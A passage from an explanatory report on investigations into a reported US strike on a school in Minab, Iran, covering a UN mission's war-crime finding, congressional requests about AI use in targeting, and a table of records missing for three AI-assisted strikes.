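The latest published findings from an official body are therefore those of the UN mission, which in September found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. According to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, the mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which ruled out a stray missile or damage from an attack on the base. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, describes this as intentional targeting of a school building. But the finding need not mean that the attackers knew it was a school, since a missile aimed using an outdated database entry would also hit its intended point.

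Accounts differ on which crime the mission alleged. Gulf News and Anzalone quote it as alleging the crime of "launching" indiscriminate attacks, while EconoTimes quotes it as alleging that of making a civilian object the object of an attack. The White House and the State Department rejected the mission's report, which is not legally binding.

Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) calls on investigators to consider whether those responsible acted deliberately or recklessly, and what they knew or should have known about the school. The answer depends partly on whether MSS showed them the age of its data, because an officer who saw a 2019 date and went ahead is in a different position from one whose screen showed no date.

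Members of Congress have asked similar questions since March, when more than 120 Democrats wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how much the military had used AI in the strikes on Iran and whether the Pentagon would investigate the school attack as a war crime. In July, lawmakers demanded the findings of the Pentagon's investigation into the school attack (Stewart and Ali (2026), *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). On 13 October, Representative Jason Crow asked Hegseth for a release date. Democratic senators have separately asked for an inquiry into AI errors in military operations, according to Law360's *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations*.

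### What is missing from each record

| Item | Barisha | Somalia | Minab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image and date | Not public; almost certainly aerial video | Not public; developers trained the models on drone footage | Satellite images, reportedly seven years old |
| Model version and threshold | Not public | Not public, nor is the list of strikes that used Maven | No detector known to be involved; MSS version and settings not public |
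| Output and score | A vehicle; exact label and score not public | Not public | A recommended target; its rank and the reasons for it not public |
| What the operator saw | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| Other checks | Not public | Not public | Earlier reviews of the building; no assessment by civilian-harm specialists; vetting unclear |
| Who decided | The ground commander | Not public | Central Command officers created the coordinates; who approved the strike is not public |

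Some of the missing items may exist in classified files, and others may never have been saved. On 29 October, the senior Democrats on two House committees asked for a closed-door briefing on how long the government keeps AI-related documents and on its contracts with vendors (Wilkinson (2026), *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*). Both affect what an investigator can recover, since a vendor may hold the only copy of an old model version and may delete it when the contract ends.

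The saved images need not take up much storage. An uncompressed colour tile of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels is about 3 megabytes, so 100 tiles for each of 1,000 strikes would take up about 300 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop.
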